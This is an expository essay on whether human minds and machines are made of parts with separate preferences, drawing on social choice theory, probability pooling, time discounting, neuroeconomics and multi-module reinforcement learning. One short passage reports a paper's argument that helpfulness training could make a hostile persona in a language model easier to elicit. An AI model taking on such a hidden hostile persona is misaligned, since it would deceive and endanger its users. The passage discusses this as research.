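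The parts of one body also don't have to disagree in every possible way. If none of Carla's three parts ranked soup last among the three meals, majority voting couldn't produce a cycle.

Arrow's theorem is therefore a problem mainly for a mind whose parts disagree freely, have no dictator among them and can express only rankings. Such a mind has to give up one of the theorem's other conditions. It might have circular preferences like Carla's, or let irrelevant options affect its choices, as slime moulds do when offered a decoy. Bar-Hillel and Margalit argue that circular preferences are sometimes less trouble than the alternatives.

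### Fixed weights

Suppose next that the parts rank lotteries as well as meals. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the whole then has very little freedom, given three assumptions. Every part ranks lotteries by expected utility, the whole does too, and the whole ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever every part does. It follows that the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities,

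U(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + c,

where c is a constant and none of the weights is negative.

We can see why with two parts, Hunger and Sleep. Each lottery has an expected utility for Hunger and one for Sleep. If two lotteries have the same pair of expected utilities, both parts are indifferent between them, so the whole must be too. The whole's utility therefore depends only on the pair. If a meal is worth (1, 0) and a nap (0, 1), a fair coin toss between them is worth (½, ½). Because the whole uses expected utility, it must value the toss exactly halfway between the meal and the nap. It must likewise value any other mixture at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes, and only a weighted sum of the parts' utilities (plus a constant) has this property.

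One of Ben's utility functions gave curry, soup and salad the values 1, ½ and 0, and the other gave them ½, 0 and 1. If he filled in the gaps in his preferences and kept to Harsanyi's assumptions, he would have to give the first function some weight w and the second 1 − w, but the theorem doesn't determine w. With w below ⅓, he would rank salad first, then curry, then soup. Between ⅓ and ⅔, he would rank curry first, then salad, then soup. Above ⅔, he would rank curry first, then soup, then salad.

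The weights also don't measure how much each part matters, since doubling all of Hunger's utilities and halving its weight changes nothing. The whole can't care about giving each part a chance. If it values a meal and a nap equally, it must value a coin toss between them just as much. Someone who prefers the toss because it gives both parts a chance violates the independence condition.

Minsky's principle of noncompromise, by which a long quarrel between two parts passes control to others, doesn't fit this formula. Suppose Builder and Wrecker would both rather add two more blocks and then smash the tower than leave for a snack. A whole that gave positive weight to these two parts and none to any other would never choose the snack. If we also give Eat enough weight, the snack can win, but then it should win at once. In Minsky's account it wins only after the quarrel has lasted a while, even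 if no part's preferences have changed.

It's better to accept that a mind with noncompromise doesn't maximise one weighted sum. A theorist could keep the sum by letting its weights change from minute to minute, or by treating "a snack after a long quarrel" as a separate option. But weights that can change whenever the theorist needs them to don't predict much, and neither do options split by their history. Noncompromise also needs only switches, not the method of combining every part's utilities that a weighted sum requires.

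### When every part gains

In Harsanyi's model, the whole can still neglect a part by giving it a tiny weight. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) ask when every part would do better, by its own standard, as a member of the whole than alone.

Lee and colleagues describe an agent as a probability distribution P over possible outcomes. This borrows from active inference, a theory in which agents predict, and so favour, the outcomes they want to bring about. The agent acts by drawing an outcome from P. Its welfare from an outcome o is log P(o), so it prefers outcomes it considers more likely. They choose this measure because training a language model amounts to raising the log-probability it gives to text.

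There are two standard ways to combine several distributions, using weights βᵢ that add up to 1. Linear pooling averages the probabilities:

P(o) = β₁P₁(o) + β₂P₂(o) + … + βₙPₙ(o).

This has the same effect as choosing a part at random, with its weight as its chance of selection, and letting it act alone. Logarithmic pooling multiplies the probabilities instead:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

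where Z makes the results add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the parts' welfare, as in Harsanyi's theorem. The difference is that the whole draws an outcome at random from the pool, rather than always choosing the best one. A part that gives an outcome zero probability also has a veto, because anything multiplied by zero is zero.

For example, suppose Hunger and Boredom both strongly favour supper at home, but have different second choices. They have equal weights. (The probabilities follow a recipe from the paper.)

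| | Supper at home | Restaurant | Cinema | Expected welfare of each part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger alone | 0.899 | 0.100 | 0.001 | −0.333 |
| Boredom alone | 0.899 | 0.001 | 0.100 | −0.333 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.978 | 0.011 | 0.011 | −0.204 |
| Linear pool | 0.899 | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | −0.561 |

Logarithmic pooling nearly eliminates the two outings, because each is very unlikely for one of the parts. Both parts gain because they get their favourite outcome more often. With linear pooling, supper is no more likely than before, and each part now spends about 5% of evenings on an outing it strongly dislikes.

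Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never make one part better off without making another worse off. Logarithmic pooling can benefit every part, however many there are, if there are at least three outcomes. With only two outcomes, it can't benefit both of two parts that differ. Suppose Hunger gives supper a probability of 0.9 and the cinema 0.1, while Boredom gives supper 0.6 and the cinema 0.4. Logarithmic pooling gives supper about 0.79. Boredom gains because it also favours supper, but Hunger loses. If Boredom favoured the cinema, both parts would lose, because each would get its favourite less often than it would alone.

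Even with three outcomes, some groups of parts are so incompatible that at least one loses however the parts are weighted. Splitting a part into near-copies of itself doesn't help, because the copies can't all gain from being pooled.

But much of the benefit of joining comes from becoming more decisive, and a part that could choose its best option wouldn't need partners for that, so these gains aren't quite what we usually mean by gains from cooperation. In the example, if Hunger could choose supper every evening, its welfare would be log 0.899, or −0.106, which is better than in the pool. It does worse alone only because in the model it draws its outcomes at random, so it sometimes gets things it hardly likes.

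The model also can't distinguish what a part expects from what it wants. It has to treat a hungry part that expects to go without supper as liking the prospect. The main theorems cover only a single moment with fixed weights, so they leave out negotiation, learning and changes of control. The model describes how agents would combine, but not what makes something an agent. A loaded die also has a probability distribution over outcomes, but it wouldn't adapt to get a six if we changed the table.

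Lee and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain why training a language model to be helpful might make a hostile character easier to bring out. If the weight of a helpful part rises but the whole has to stay nearly the same, something must offset the increase. That could be a larger weight on an opposing part or smaller weights on other helpful parts. Lee and colleagues stress that these "personas" are components of a mathematical model and needn't correspond to any identifiable mechanism inside a real language model.

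### One theory for parts and wholes

This work belongs to a larger project. Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that researchers lack good mathematics for agents made of other agents, such as companies made of departments or states made of citizens. He compares the situation to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals and gamblers each understood parts of the subject but nobody had a common framework. He wants a theory that meets three requirements:

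1. It describes parts and wholes as the same type of thing.
2. It can express real situations, such as a conflict between levels, or a whole that gains agency at the expense of its parts.
3. It represents intentions, for instance as goals or beliefs.

Majority voting fails the first requirement because parts with consistent preferences can form a whole with inconsistent ones. A committee with vetoes also fails, because its members' rankings are complete but the committee's ranking is not. Harsanyi's theorem meets the requirement by combining utility maximisers into another utility maximiser, as does logarithmic pooling, which combines distributions into another distribution.

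They do less well on the second requirement. Harsanyi's fixed weights can't represent a whole gradually taking over from its parts. Logarithmic pooling can at least represent some conflicts between levels. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For example, a person might benefit from joining a hard-working team while the part of them that wants to sleep loses out.

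Kulveit also wants a way to express whether a whole is kind to its parts. He thinks some people have something like an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motivations, while he tries to get his own desires to cooperate. In his scheme, the whole needn't be more powerful than its parts. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is a sort of agent, but much weaker than any of its members.

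Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the pooling paper, prefers the word "coalitional" to "hierarchical". In a comment on *Hierarchical Agency*, he points out that a theory whose three layers do three different jobs is hierarchical but doesn't describe every level in the same way. Coalitions usually divide into smaller coalitions, as countries divide into provinces and political parties into factions. Minsky's theory is hierarchical but not coalitional in this sense, because his agencies eventually divide into mindless switches.

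An obvious objection to the project is that most components of a mind aren't much like agents. One may detect the edges of a block, another may store a telephone number, and a third may keep a walker's steps in time. These components have abilities and tendencies, but those aren't rankings of outcomes. A theorist could fit a utility function to each component, but the same can be done for a falling stone, so the fit wouldn't show that the component has preferences.

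Kulveit can accept much of this, since he considers only systems in which it is useful to treat at least two levels as agents, and he uses Dennett's intentional stance to identify them. Hunger and the whole person might qualify even if edge detectors don't. But then the theory has to stop at some level, and something else must explain how parts that aren't agents produce an agent. The mathematics of pooling doesn't provide that explanation, because it never reaches anything simpler than an agent. Lee and colleagues prove that any agent that gives every outcome a nonzero probability can be divided into as many different agents as we like, and that each of these can be divided again.

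## Does the human brain contain parts with separate preferences?

The mathematics of pooling describes how inner agents would combine, but only evidence about people can show whether people have such agents. The main behavioural evidence is weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting against your better judgement. Ana, whose lunch preferences were consistent, decides at noon not to drink wine that evening because she wants a clear head the next day. At ten o'clock she pours herself a glass, and in the morning she regrets it. She learned nothing relevant between noon and ten, and nobody made her drink. A natural explanation is that one part of her made the resolution and another part broke it.

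### How one formula reverses a choice

In experiments, people and other animals often value delayed rewards roughly according to a hyperbola,

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is what the reward would be worth immediately, D is the delay, and k measures impatience. Suppose that the wine is worth 50 to Ana and the clear head 100, that the wine is available at 10 p.m. and the clear head at 7 a.m., and that k is 1/8 per hour. (The numbers are invented.)

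| Time | Value of the wine | Value of the clear head |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 22.2 | 29.6 |
| 6 p.m. | 33.3 | 38.1 |
| 9 p.m. | 44.4 | 44.4 |
| 10 p.m. | 50.0 | 47.1 |

Both rewards gain value as they get closer, but the wine gains proportionally faster because it is nearer. The two have equal value at nine, and the wine has more by ten.

Economists usually treat exponential discounting, V = A × dᴰ, as the rational standard. Each passing hour then multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order can't change. If d is 0.95, the clear head is worth 63 at ten o'clock and Ana never prefers the wine. If d is 0.9, it is worth only 39, and she prefers the wine all day.

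At any given moment, Ana's ranking is complete and transitive, so her answers to a questionnaire at noon would be consistent. A trader could still exploit her by coming back later. At noon she would pay 10 cents to give up a voucher for the wine, and at ten that night she would pay 10 cents to get it back.

None of this requires two parts, since a single valuer that uses one formula with one k will reverse its choice. But the same formula can also come from a crowd. Suppose that a person contains a great many valuers, each of which discounts exponentially at its own rate r and so never reverses a choice. If high rates are rarer than low ones, in such a way that the rates follow an exponential distribution with average k, then the average of all their valuations is

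∫₀^∞ A e^(−rD) × (1/k) e^(−r/k) dr = A / (1 + kD),

which is exactly the hyperbola. When both rewards are far off, the impatient valuers count both as worth almost nothing, so the patient ones decide. When the wine is on the table, the impatient ones give it nearly its full value and tip the balance. Ana's choices would be identical in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether she has one inconsistent valuer or many consistent ones.

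### Interests, planners and doers

In his 1992 book *Picoeconomics*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie builds an account of the self around these reversals, treating a person as a population of "interests". Each interest develops around getting a certain kind of reward, and survives because it sometimes succeeds. Ana's interest in a clear head dominates for most of the day, but her interest in wine dominates for a short time around ten o'clock each evening. Her interest in a clear head therefore has to act in advance, perhaps by not buying any wine, or find some way to influence the later choice.

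Ainslie thinks that people often do this by treating each choice as a precedent. Suppose at ten o'clock Ana sees herself as choosing for tonight and tomorrow night together. Two evenings of wine are then worth 50 + 12.5 = 62.5 to her, and two clear mornings are worth 47.1 + 19.5 = 66.6, so she abstains. Over seven nights, the totals are about 84 for wine and 106 for clear mornings. Grouping choices would not change an exponential discounter's decision, because the values of wine and a clear morning shrink in the same proportion with each later night.

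But Ana has a better option: drinking tonight and abstaining from tomorrow on, which is worth 50 + 19.5 = 69.5. She will keep her rule only if she thinks that breaking it tonight makes her likely to break it again. If abstaining tonight would guarantee that she abstains tomorrow, she will keep the rule only if drinking tonight carries at least a 42% chance of another lapse. Ainslie compares this with a repeated game in which each player cooperates only as long as the others seem likely to. The players here are Ana tonight and Ana on later nights.

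In Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin's 1981 model, a person consists of a far-sighted planner, which has permanent authority, and a series of doers, each of which exists for one period and cares only about that period. Suppose that $300 has to last three weeks and that spending x dollars in a week gives that week's doer a utility of √x. The first doer would spend everything, for a total utility of 17.3. The planner cares about all the doers, so it would prefer to spend $100 a week, for a total of 30. It can lock money away where the doer can't reach it, or change what the doer wants by making overspending feel bad. Thaler and Shefrin took the idea from the economics of firms, where owners face similar problems with managers.

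A doer is about as simple as a part with preferences can be, since it only has to favour more now over less now. The planner has to know what every doer will enjoy, forecast the person's income and work out which rules will hold, so it would itself need explaining, as would a Hunger that plans around dinner. Ainslie's model avoids a planner by leaving no part in charge, but its interests reason about precedents and the chance of a lapse, so they seem no simpler than a planner. Perhaps the whole person does that reasoning and the interests supply only the temptations.

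In these models, different parts are in control at different times. Gosselin, Lotz and Wambst (2015), in *From Rationality to Irrationality*, instead model a conscious agent, an unconscious agent and a body that all act at once. They imagine a student who is fed and rested but feels hungry or sleepy whenever he starts to study. In their explanation, his unconscious regards studying as harmful and interferes by distorting the signals from his body.

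The body sends a signal n, positive when it needs food and negative when it is full. Its utility function is

−½(n + f)² − αns,

where f is how much the person eats, s is pressure from the unconscious, and α is positive. The value of n that maximises this is n = −f − αs. If f is 0.5, α is 1 and there is no pressure, the body signals that it is full, with n = −0.5. If s is −1, it signals hunger, with n = 0.5, though the student has eaten just as much.

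Gosselin and colleagues call the body an automaton and acknowledge that its utility function only describes how it reacts, so we could replace the function with the response rule and lose nothing. The unconscious does have goals in their model, but they chose those goals to explain the student's behaviour. They could have explained a student who can't stop studying by giving his unconscious the opposite goals.

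### Two valuers or one?

Brain scans can, in principle, provide evidence that choices don't. In 2004 Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen looked for two brain systems matching the two parameters of a formula that economists often use instead of the hyperbola. In this formula, an immediate reward u is worth u, and the same reward after a delay t is worth βδᵗu, where β is usually below 1. β reduces the value of every delayed reward by the same proportion, while δ discounts at a constant rate over the delay.

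For example, let β be 0.8 and δ be so close to 1 that we can ignore it over a day. Then $10 today beats $11 tomorrow, which is worth $8.80. If we delay both payments by a year, β reduces both, and the $11 payment beats the $10 payment, $8.80 to $8.

McClure and his colleagues scanned 14 people while they chose between a smaller, earlier payment and a larger, later one. The payments ranged from $5 to $40 and from the same day to six weeks later, with at least two weeks between the two options. Each participant received the payment they had picked in one randomly selected choice. The scans used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity.

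- Several regions responded more strongly when one of the payments was available that day. They included the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex, and the researchers called them β areas.
- Other regions, mainly in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex, responded about equally whatever the delay, and more strongly when the choice was difficult. The researchers called these δ areas.
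- When same-day money was on offer and participants chose to wait, the δ areas were more active than the β areas. When they took the early money, the two groups were about equally active.

*Time Discounting for Primary Rewards* (McClure, Ericson and colleagues, 2007) extended these findings to thirsty people choosing between drinks of juice or water, with delays of minutes instead of weeks.

There is a simpler explanation for the 2004 result than an impatient part and a patient part competing for control. The β areas might respond to how attractive a choice is, and a choice that includes money today is usually more attractive. McClure and his colleagues anticipated this and tried to remove the effect of value from their data by assuming that participants discounted at a constant 7.5% a week. A constant rate leaves out the extra appeal of immediate money, which might be what drives the β areas,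 so this correction could not have ruled out the simpler explanation.

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested it in 2007 by estimating each person's discount rate, k. Ten people chose repeatedly between $20 immediately and a larger sum later, and only the later sum and its delay changed. For example, $40 in 30 days is worth 40/1.3 = $30.77 to someone whose k is 0.01 per day, and 40/2.5 = $16 to someone whose k is 0.05. The first person will wait for the $40 and the second will take the $20. If the β areas belonged to an impatient valuer, their activity should fall more steeply with delay than the value inferred from people's choices. Kable and Glimcher found instead that activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex followed the value inferred from each person's choices, including for rewards with long delays.

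This is strong evidence that those regions don't contain a part that values only immediate rewards, but weaker evidence that they contain a single valuer. An fMRI signal averages over very many neurons, and a mixture of neurons with high and low discount rates could produce the same hyperbola as a single valuer, just as a mixture could in Ana's choices.

Later studies support both sides on different points. In *Delay discounting without decision-making*, people classified rewards without choosing between them. The medial prefrontal cortex, ventral striatum and amygdala responded no differently to rewards 10 and 100 days away, which fits McClure's idea that immediacy matters in itself. But participants may have ignored the difference between the two delays because they had no decision to make. *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity* pools results from many experiments and finds that choosing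 the smaller, sooner reward activates largely the same network as subjective value does, which fits Kable and Glimcher better. It also finds no region that is consistently more active when people choose to wait. This counts somewhat against a separate patient system, though a δ system that responded to every choice would not show up in such a comparison.

Some researchers have moved away from the choice between one valuer and two. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Connectivity as Long-Term Correlate of Temporal Discounting* reports that people's discount rates are related both to connections within a proposed single valuation system and to that system's connections with the β and δ areas. These relationships all had the same sign, which we would not expect if the β and δ areas opposed each other. The paper favours a model with separate components for evaluating options, exercising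 self-control and imagining outcomes. Only the first would have to compare options. The component that imagines outcomes might change Ana's choice by making tomorrow morning more vivid to her, without having any preferences itself.

Dieting raises the same issue without delays. According to *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices*, brain imaging suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines a food's healthiness and tastiness into one value. A person torn between salad and cake would then care about both health and taste, but only one part of the brain would value the options.

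### Juice on one scale

Recordings from single neurons avoid the averaging problem. *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2006) reports recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, in monkeys choosing between drinks. Some neurons there responded to the value of a drink on offer or of the drink the monkey chose, regardless of which side the drink was on or which way the monkey had to move.

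The value here comes from the monkey's choices. Suppose a monkey is indifferent between one drop of grape juice and two drops of apple juice, and between one drop of apple juice and three drops of water. If a drop of water is worth 1, a drop of apple juice is worth 3 and a drop of grape juice is worth 6. A neuron that encodes the value of what the monkey chooses should respond about equally to one drop of grape juice and six drops of water, even though the drinks differ in type and amount. In Harvard Gazette's *Attention shoppers* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa explains that other neurons respond to separate attributes such as colour and taste, which a chooser has to combine.

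A second study, *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant* (Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, 2007), looked at what happens when the available options change. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity, the orbitofrontal cortex, and neuroeconomics* (2007) compares the result to a diner whose neurons respond the same way to steak whether the alternative is salmon or lobster. This consistency might be how a brain avoids the circular preferences of some of Shafir's honeybees.

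Minsky suspected that minds contain some common quantity of this kind and wanted their parts to trade with it, but nothing in these experiments suggests that neurons trade. A neuron whose activity rises with the value of grape juice represents that value without preferring the juice. The comparison between juices seems to happen in a larger circuit. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* describes three groups of neurons, which encode the value of each offer, the identity of the chosen juice, and the value of the chosen offer. Weak electrical stimulation of the area disrupted the comparison without changing the value of the offers. Any preference for grape juice would belong to this circuit or to the whole monkey.

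Some neuroscientists doubt that these neurons encode value. Hayden and Niv, in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, accept that the activity of many neurons rises and falls with value, but question whether any neurons specifically encode it. Marginal Revolution, in *Does economic value reside in the brain?* (2020), quotes an early version of their abstract, in which they argue that the economic concept of value itself limits our ability to find its neural basis. Experimenters infer the value of grape juice from the monkey's choices, and then look for neurons whose activity matches. But a more valuable drink probably also attracts more attention and causes more excitement, and a neuron that tracked either of those would match as well. A brain could also learn directly which action to take in each situation without giving the options any values, in which case it would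 choose as if it contained a ranking even though it didn't.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) point out in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex to make simple choices between rewards whose values they have experienced directly. They discuss the view that this area represents how a task or environment is organised, which an animal can use to predict many things, including value. This makes the area less likely to hold a common scale of value, though it doesn't show that the brain has no such scale.

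### Regulators with set points

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel*, a series of blog posts from 2025, cites Hayden and Niv's paper and proposes a mind that contains no values. Its parts are "governors", which work like thermostats. Each monitors one quantity, such as body temperature, and acts to keep it near a set point. The difference between the quantity and its set point is the governor's error. There are governors for hunger, pain and fatigue, and supposedly for status and cleanliness too.

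The argument against values uses the example of a mouse in a cage with two levers. The red lever warms the cage and the blue one cools it.

1. The cage is too hot. The mouse tries the red lever, which makes things worse, and gives it a value of −1. The blue lever helps, so it gets +1.
2. The mouse goes on pressing the blue lever until the cage is too cold. The value of the blue lever falls to 0, and the mouse stops.
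3. The mouse is now cold, but it won't touch the red lever, because in its experience that lever has only ever made things worse.

Two governors would do better, one to keep the mouse from getting too cold and the other to keep it from getting too hot. Both learn how the levers affect the temperature, and each uses what it has learned when it has an error to correct.

The story shows a problem with a mouse that stores one number for each lever, but few people who believe in neural values would design a mouse that way. The learning program that stored separate numbers for eating when hungry and drinking when thirsty wouldn't get stuck like this. Slime Mold Time Mold reply that a real mouse would need thousands of numbers for thousands of situations, and that nothing it learned in one would help it in another. That is a reasonable objection to a table of numbers, but a formula would avoid it,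 as one did for ranking meals. The mouse could value each action by how much closer it brings the temperature to a comfortable level, which is very close to what the governors do.

A simple regulator, like the one that makes a cold baby shiver, doesn't have to rank anything. Each governor in the series, however, records which actions change its variable and by how much, then votes for the ones it ranks highest. Suppose the mouse is five degrees too cold, and the red lever would warm it by one degree and a campfire by five. The cold governor should rank the fire above the lever, and the lever above doing nothing. By Spurrett's standard, such a governor seems to have preferences, though only about temperature.

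Weighting the governors' votes also brings value back into the model. Slime Mold Time Mold explain differences in personality partly by giving some governors more votes than others, so that a person whose fear has a weight of 2 is cowardly and one whose fear has a weight of 0.5 is brave. Suppose leaving a warm nest to find food would reduce the hunger governor's error by 3 units and increase the cold governor's error by 2. If both have a weight of 1 and vote in proportion to these changes, the animal goes out, by 3 votes to 2. If the cold governor has a weight of 2, the animal stays in, by 4 votes to 3. The weights set an exchange rate between hunger and cold, so the animal behaves as though it had put food and warmth on one scale, even though no single governor needs to represent that rate.

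The evidence for some governors is much better than for others. People's bodies maintain nearly the same temperature, about 98.6 °F, and similar levels of potassium in the blood, and physiologists can measure both. Slime Mold Time Mold admit that they don't know what units danger is measured in. A theorist who can't measure either the quantity or its set point can explain any change in behaviour by saying that one of them changed.

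### Protectors and habits

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and artificial intelligence, argues in *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* that akrasia is disagreement among subagents about what to do. He draws on Internal Family Systems, Richard Schwartz's form of psychotherapy, which treats the mind as a family of parts. In Sotala's version, a planning subagent looks for the best thing to do, but subagents called protectors can overrule it to keep something that once went very badly from happening again. Other subagents, called exiles, hold the painful memories.

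Sotala gives the example of Eric, who learned as a child that disagreeing with people was unsafe. One protector makes him agree to every request. As an adult he takes on too much, so a second protector keeps him away from people who might ask him for things. This doesn't fully work either, so a third makes him exhausted and depressed, which gives him an acceptable excuse for not doing what he promised. Each later protector only fixes a problem that the previous ones left, and no part planned the whole arrangement.

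On this account, a person who can't drop a bad habit doesn't really know that dropping it would be better, because only some of their subsystems believe it. Sotala connects this with a model of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. In this model, different systems send bids for or against an action, and the basal ganglia inhibit the losing systems until one action wins. Bids about survival carry more weight than bids about, say, creative exploration. Sotala thinks the weighted bids amount to something like a calculation of expected utility.

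The model of the basal ganglia gives his theory some support, but bids alone don't show that the bidders have preferences, as we saw with Hunger. Sotala, for example, calls the old habit of checking a phone when bored a subagent, though he acknowledges that this is a drastic simplification. But the habit is one response to one cue, so it fails Bennett's unity condition completely.

Habit could also explain weakness of will without two sets of preferences. Sotala describes research that distinguishes goal-directed control, which depends on how good the predicted outcomes are, from habitual control, in which a cue triggers a response fairly directly. Long practice and stress both favour habit. Ana may want a clear head at ten o'clock as much as she did at noon, but pour the wine because she always does when she sits down. She would then have one set of preferences and a habit that operates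 independently of them. If she reached for the bottle even on a night when she didn't feel like wine, habit would be a better explanation than a part of her that wants to drink.

Sotala also quotes Minsky on how people bribe themselves, for example by promising themselves free time once they finish a project. Minsky thinks this works only if agencies learn something about one another's dispositions, and that people often break these bargains or demand a larger reward. This is closer to real bargaining than anything in the story of Professor Challenger, though the bargainers would need to be much larger than Builder or Grasp.

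The parts that people describe in therapy are larger too. In *The Self*, Minsky (2005) gives Joan, the traveller to New York, business, ethical and social selves that would each make different decisions. He adds that these sub-personalities share most of her skills and common-sense knowledge. They are therefore less separate than two machines in a factory, and may be more like different settings of one machine.

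If Eric tells his therapist that part of him is terrified of refusing, this is good evidence that he fears refusing and that he doesn't wholly identify with the fear. If he improves after "talking to" the part, the method may be useful. Neither fact shows that the part existed before the therapist asked about it. People are good at speaking as characters, and a client who has learned the therapy's vocabulary will probably find parts that fit it. Eric might also have improved because he revisited an old memory with someone sympathetic, which many therapies offer without mentioning parts.

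A prediction that Eric hadn't already made himself would be more convincing. If his exhaustion protects him from having to keep promises, it should lift during a month when nobody can ask him for anything and return shortly before he goes back to work. A purely physical illness wouldn't follow that pattern, but ordinary dread of work might. Even this result would therefore show only that the exhaustion depends on what he expects, not that a protector is producing it for a purpose.

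### Masks and gears

Gordon Worley, who has written about the same ideas as Sotala, thinks the psyche is a single process with inconsistent preferences and doesn't divide into subagents. He compares it to a box of gears in which each gear is a preference. The gears sometimes turn together and sometimes grind against each other, and a person's behaviour results from all of them at once.

Worley's main objection is that subagents are an unnecessary addition, since they seem to require brain processes beyond those we have reason to believe in. He compares them to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' movements. Epicycles predicted well and were convenient, but the planets don't move that way. He explains the appeal of subagents by comparing them to theatrical masks. An actor who puts on a mask may seem to become someone else. Similarly, a person who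 speaks as Pride or Laziness expresses a few preferences that the rest usually drown out. Worley accepts that this can be very useful, and regards it as a form of play.

Worley bases part of his case on experience. For about twenty years he felt like a rider struggling to control an elephant, and he stopped feeling divided as he came to think about himself differently. His experience is no better evidence than the reports of people who feel that they are made of many parts. Both show that how we describe ourselves affects how divided we feel. Hyperbolic discounting gives Worley firmer support, because a single valuer using one formula can resolve at noon not to drink and then drink at ten that night.

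Worley's alternative is also very permissive. Its preferences, which he compares to gears, can work together or conflict in any way, so it is compatible with almost any behaviour, and Worley says it isn't clear exactly how they interact. These preferences are also parts of a sort, but unlike Sotala, he denies that they are grouped into units, each with its own outlook and ways of getting what it wants.

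That difference has observable consequences. If Ana has a subagent that likes pleasant evenings, whatever strengthens her wish for wine should usually also strengthen her wishes to stay up late and skip the washing-up, and all three should fade together. If she has only gears, a bad day at work might strengthen one of these wishes and leave the others unchanged. A diary of her evenings would provide some evidence, though tiredness can also make the wishes rise and fall together.

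## What happens when machines are built from parts with their own values?

A programmer who builds a machine out of parts can read what each part stores. Nobody can do that with the parts of Ana's brain, although her diary might show which of her wishes rise and fall together. In the 1990s, two research projects gave the parts of a machine their own values and let them compete for control.

### Bidding the expected loss

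*Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning* (Humphrys, 1996) describes a simulated house robot with conflicting jobs. It has to pick up dirt, put out fires, follow strangers, keep out of the family's way and return to a plug to recharge. At each step it moves in one of eight directions or stays still. Humphrys, who uses the word "agent" much as Minsky does, divided the robot into eight parts. Each part senses only a little of the world and has its own reward. The fire part, for example, senses only smoke and gets a reward only when the robot puts out a fire.

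Each part learns a value Q(x, a) for every action a in every situation x that it can sense. This value estimates the reward that will follow, with later rewards counting for less, and the part learns it in much the same way as the four-number program learned when to eat and when to drink. The parts then compete through a method that Humphrys calls W-learning:

1. Each part proposes the action it values most and makes a bid.
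2. The robot carries out the proposal with the highest bid.
3. Every other part calculates its loss, which is the value it expected from its own proposal minus the value it got.
4. Each of these parts moves its bid for that situation some of the way towards its loss. The winner's bid stays the same.

If part i proposed aᵢ, received a reward of rᵢ and found itself in situation y, its loss is

Qᵢ(x, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(y, b)),

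where the maximum is over the next actions b, and γ, which Humphrys set at 0.6, discounts later rewards.

Suppose that three parts have the following values and bids. (The numbers are invented.)

| Part | North | East | South | Bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Fire | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Plug | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

Dirt has the highest bid, so the robot goes north. If the values are accurate, Fire gets 0.2 instead of 0.8 and loses 0.6. If bids move halfway towards losses, Fire's bid rises to 0.45 and Plug's to 0.15. The next time the robot is in this situation, Fire wins and the robot goes east. Dirt now loses only 0.2 because east is nearly as good for it as north, so its bid falls. Plug's bid can't rise above its loss of 0.3, so Fire stays in control.

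If the robot had followed the part with the highest single value, it would have gone north, where Dirt's value was 0.9. East has the higher total across the parts, at 1.7 against 1.4 for north.

A part needs only its own values and a record of what happened when it lost in order to bid. It doesn't need information about what the other parts are, what they propose or why. These parts still have preferences by Spurrett's standard, because each compares the values of nine actions and its ranking affects what the robot does. They are also very simple, with only 1,440 stored values across all eight parts.

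Humphrys compared several ways of controlling the robot, using an overall score that gave, for example, five points for putting out a fire and one for picking up dirt.

| Method | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| One learner for all the jobs | 6.3 |
| Handwritten program with strict priorities | 8.6 |
| Five parts and a switch that learned which to obey | 13.6 |
| Eight parts with W-learning | 13.4 |
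| W-learning with bids based on everything the robot senses | 14.9 |
| Eight parts, each bidding the value of its favourite action | 15.3 |
| Eight parts that calculate their losses immediately | 18.2 |

The strict priorities did badly because the best policy mixes goals, such as by picking up dirt on the way to a fire. This supports Spurrett's argument that a fixed order of drives wastes opportunities. But the single learner had a harder task than the parts, because it faced 1.2 million possible situations, whereas Humphrys had already decided which few facts mattered to each part. The switch did slightly better than basic W-learning, which suggests that much of the improvement came from dividing up the problem rather than from bidding.

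Humphrys also had to set the sizes of the rewards. Multiplying all of a part's rewards by ten makes its bids ten times larger without changing its ranking of actions, so these sizes work like the units of the offers Carla's parts made for lunch. He used a search modelled on evolution to find combinations of sizes that scored well overall. In the best one, the dirt part received 0.87 for picking up dirt and the plug part only 0.01 for reaching the plug. The overall score therefore determined how much influence each part had, although the parts never received that score.

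Oddly, the result of the most successful method can depend on which part is randomly chosen to lead first. The leader's bid starts at zero. The part that would lose most from the leader's action takes over if its loss is greater than the leader's bid, and that loss becomes the new bid. This repeats until no part can take over. In our example, if Dirt leads first, Fire takes over with a bid of 0.6 and the robot goes east. If Plug leads first, Dirt takes over with a bid of 0.8, its loss from going south. Fire would lose only 0.6 from going north, so Dirt keeps control. If Fire leads first, Plug takes over and then Dirt, so the robot again goes north. The robot therefore goes north two times in three, although east has the higher total.

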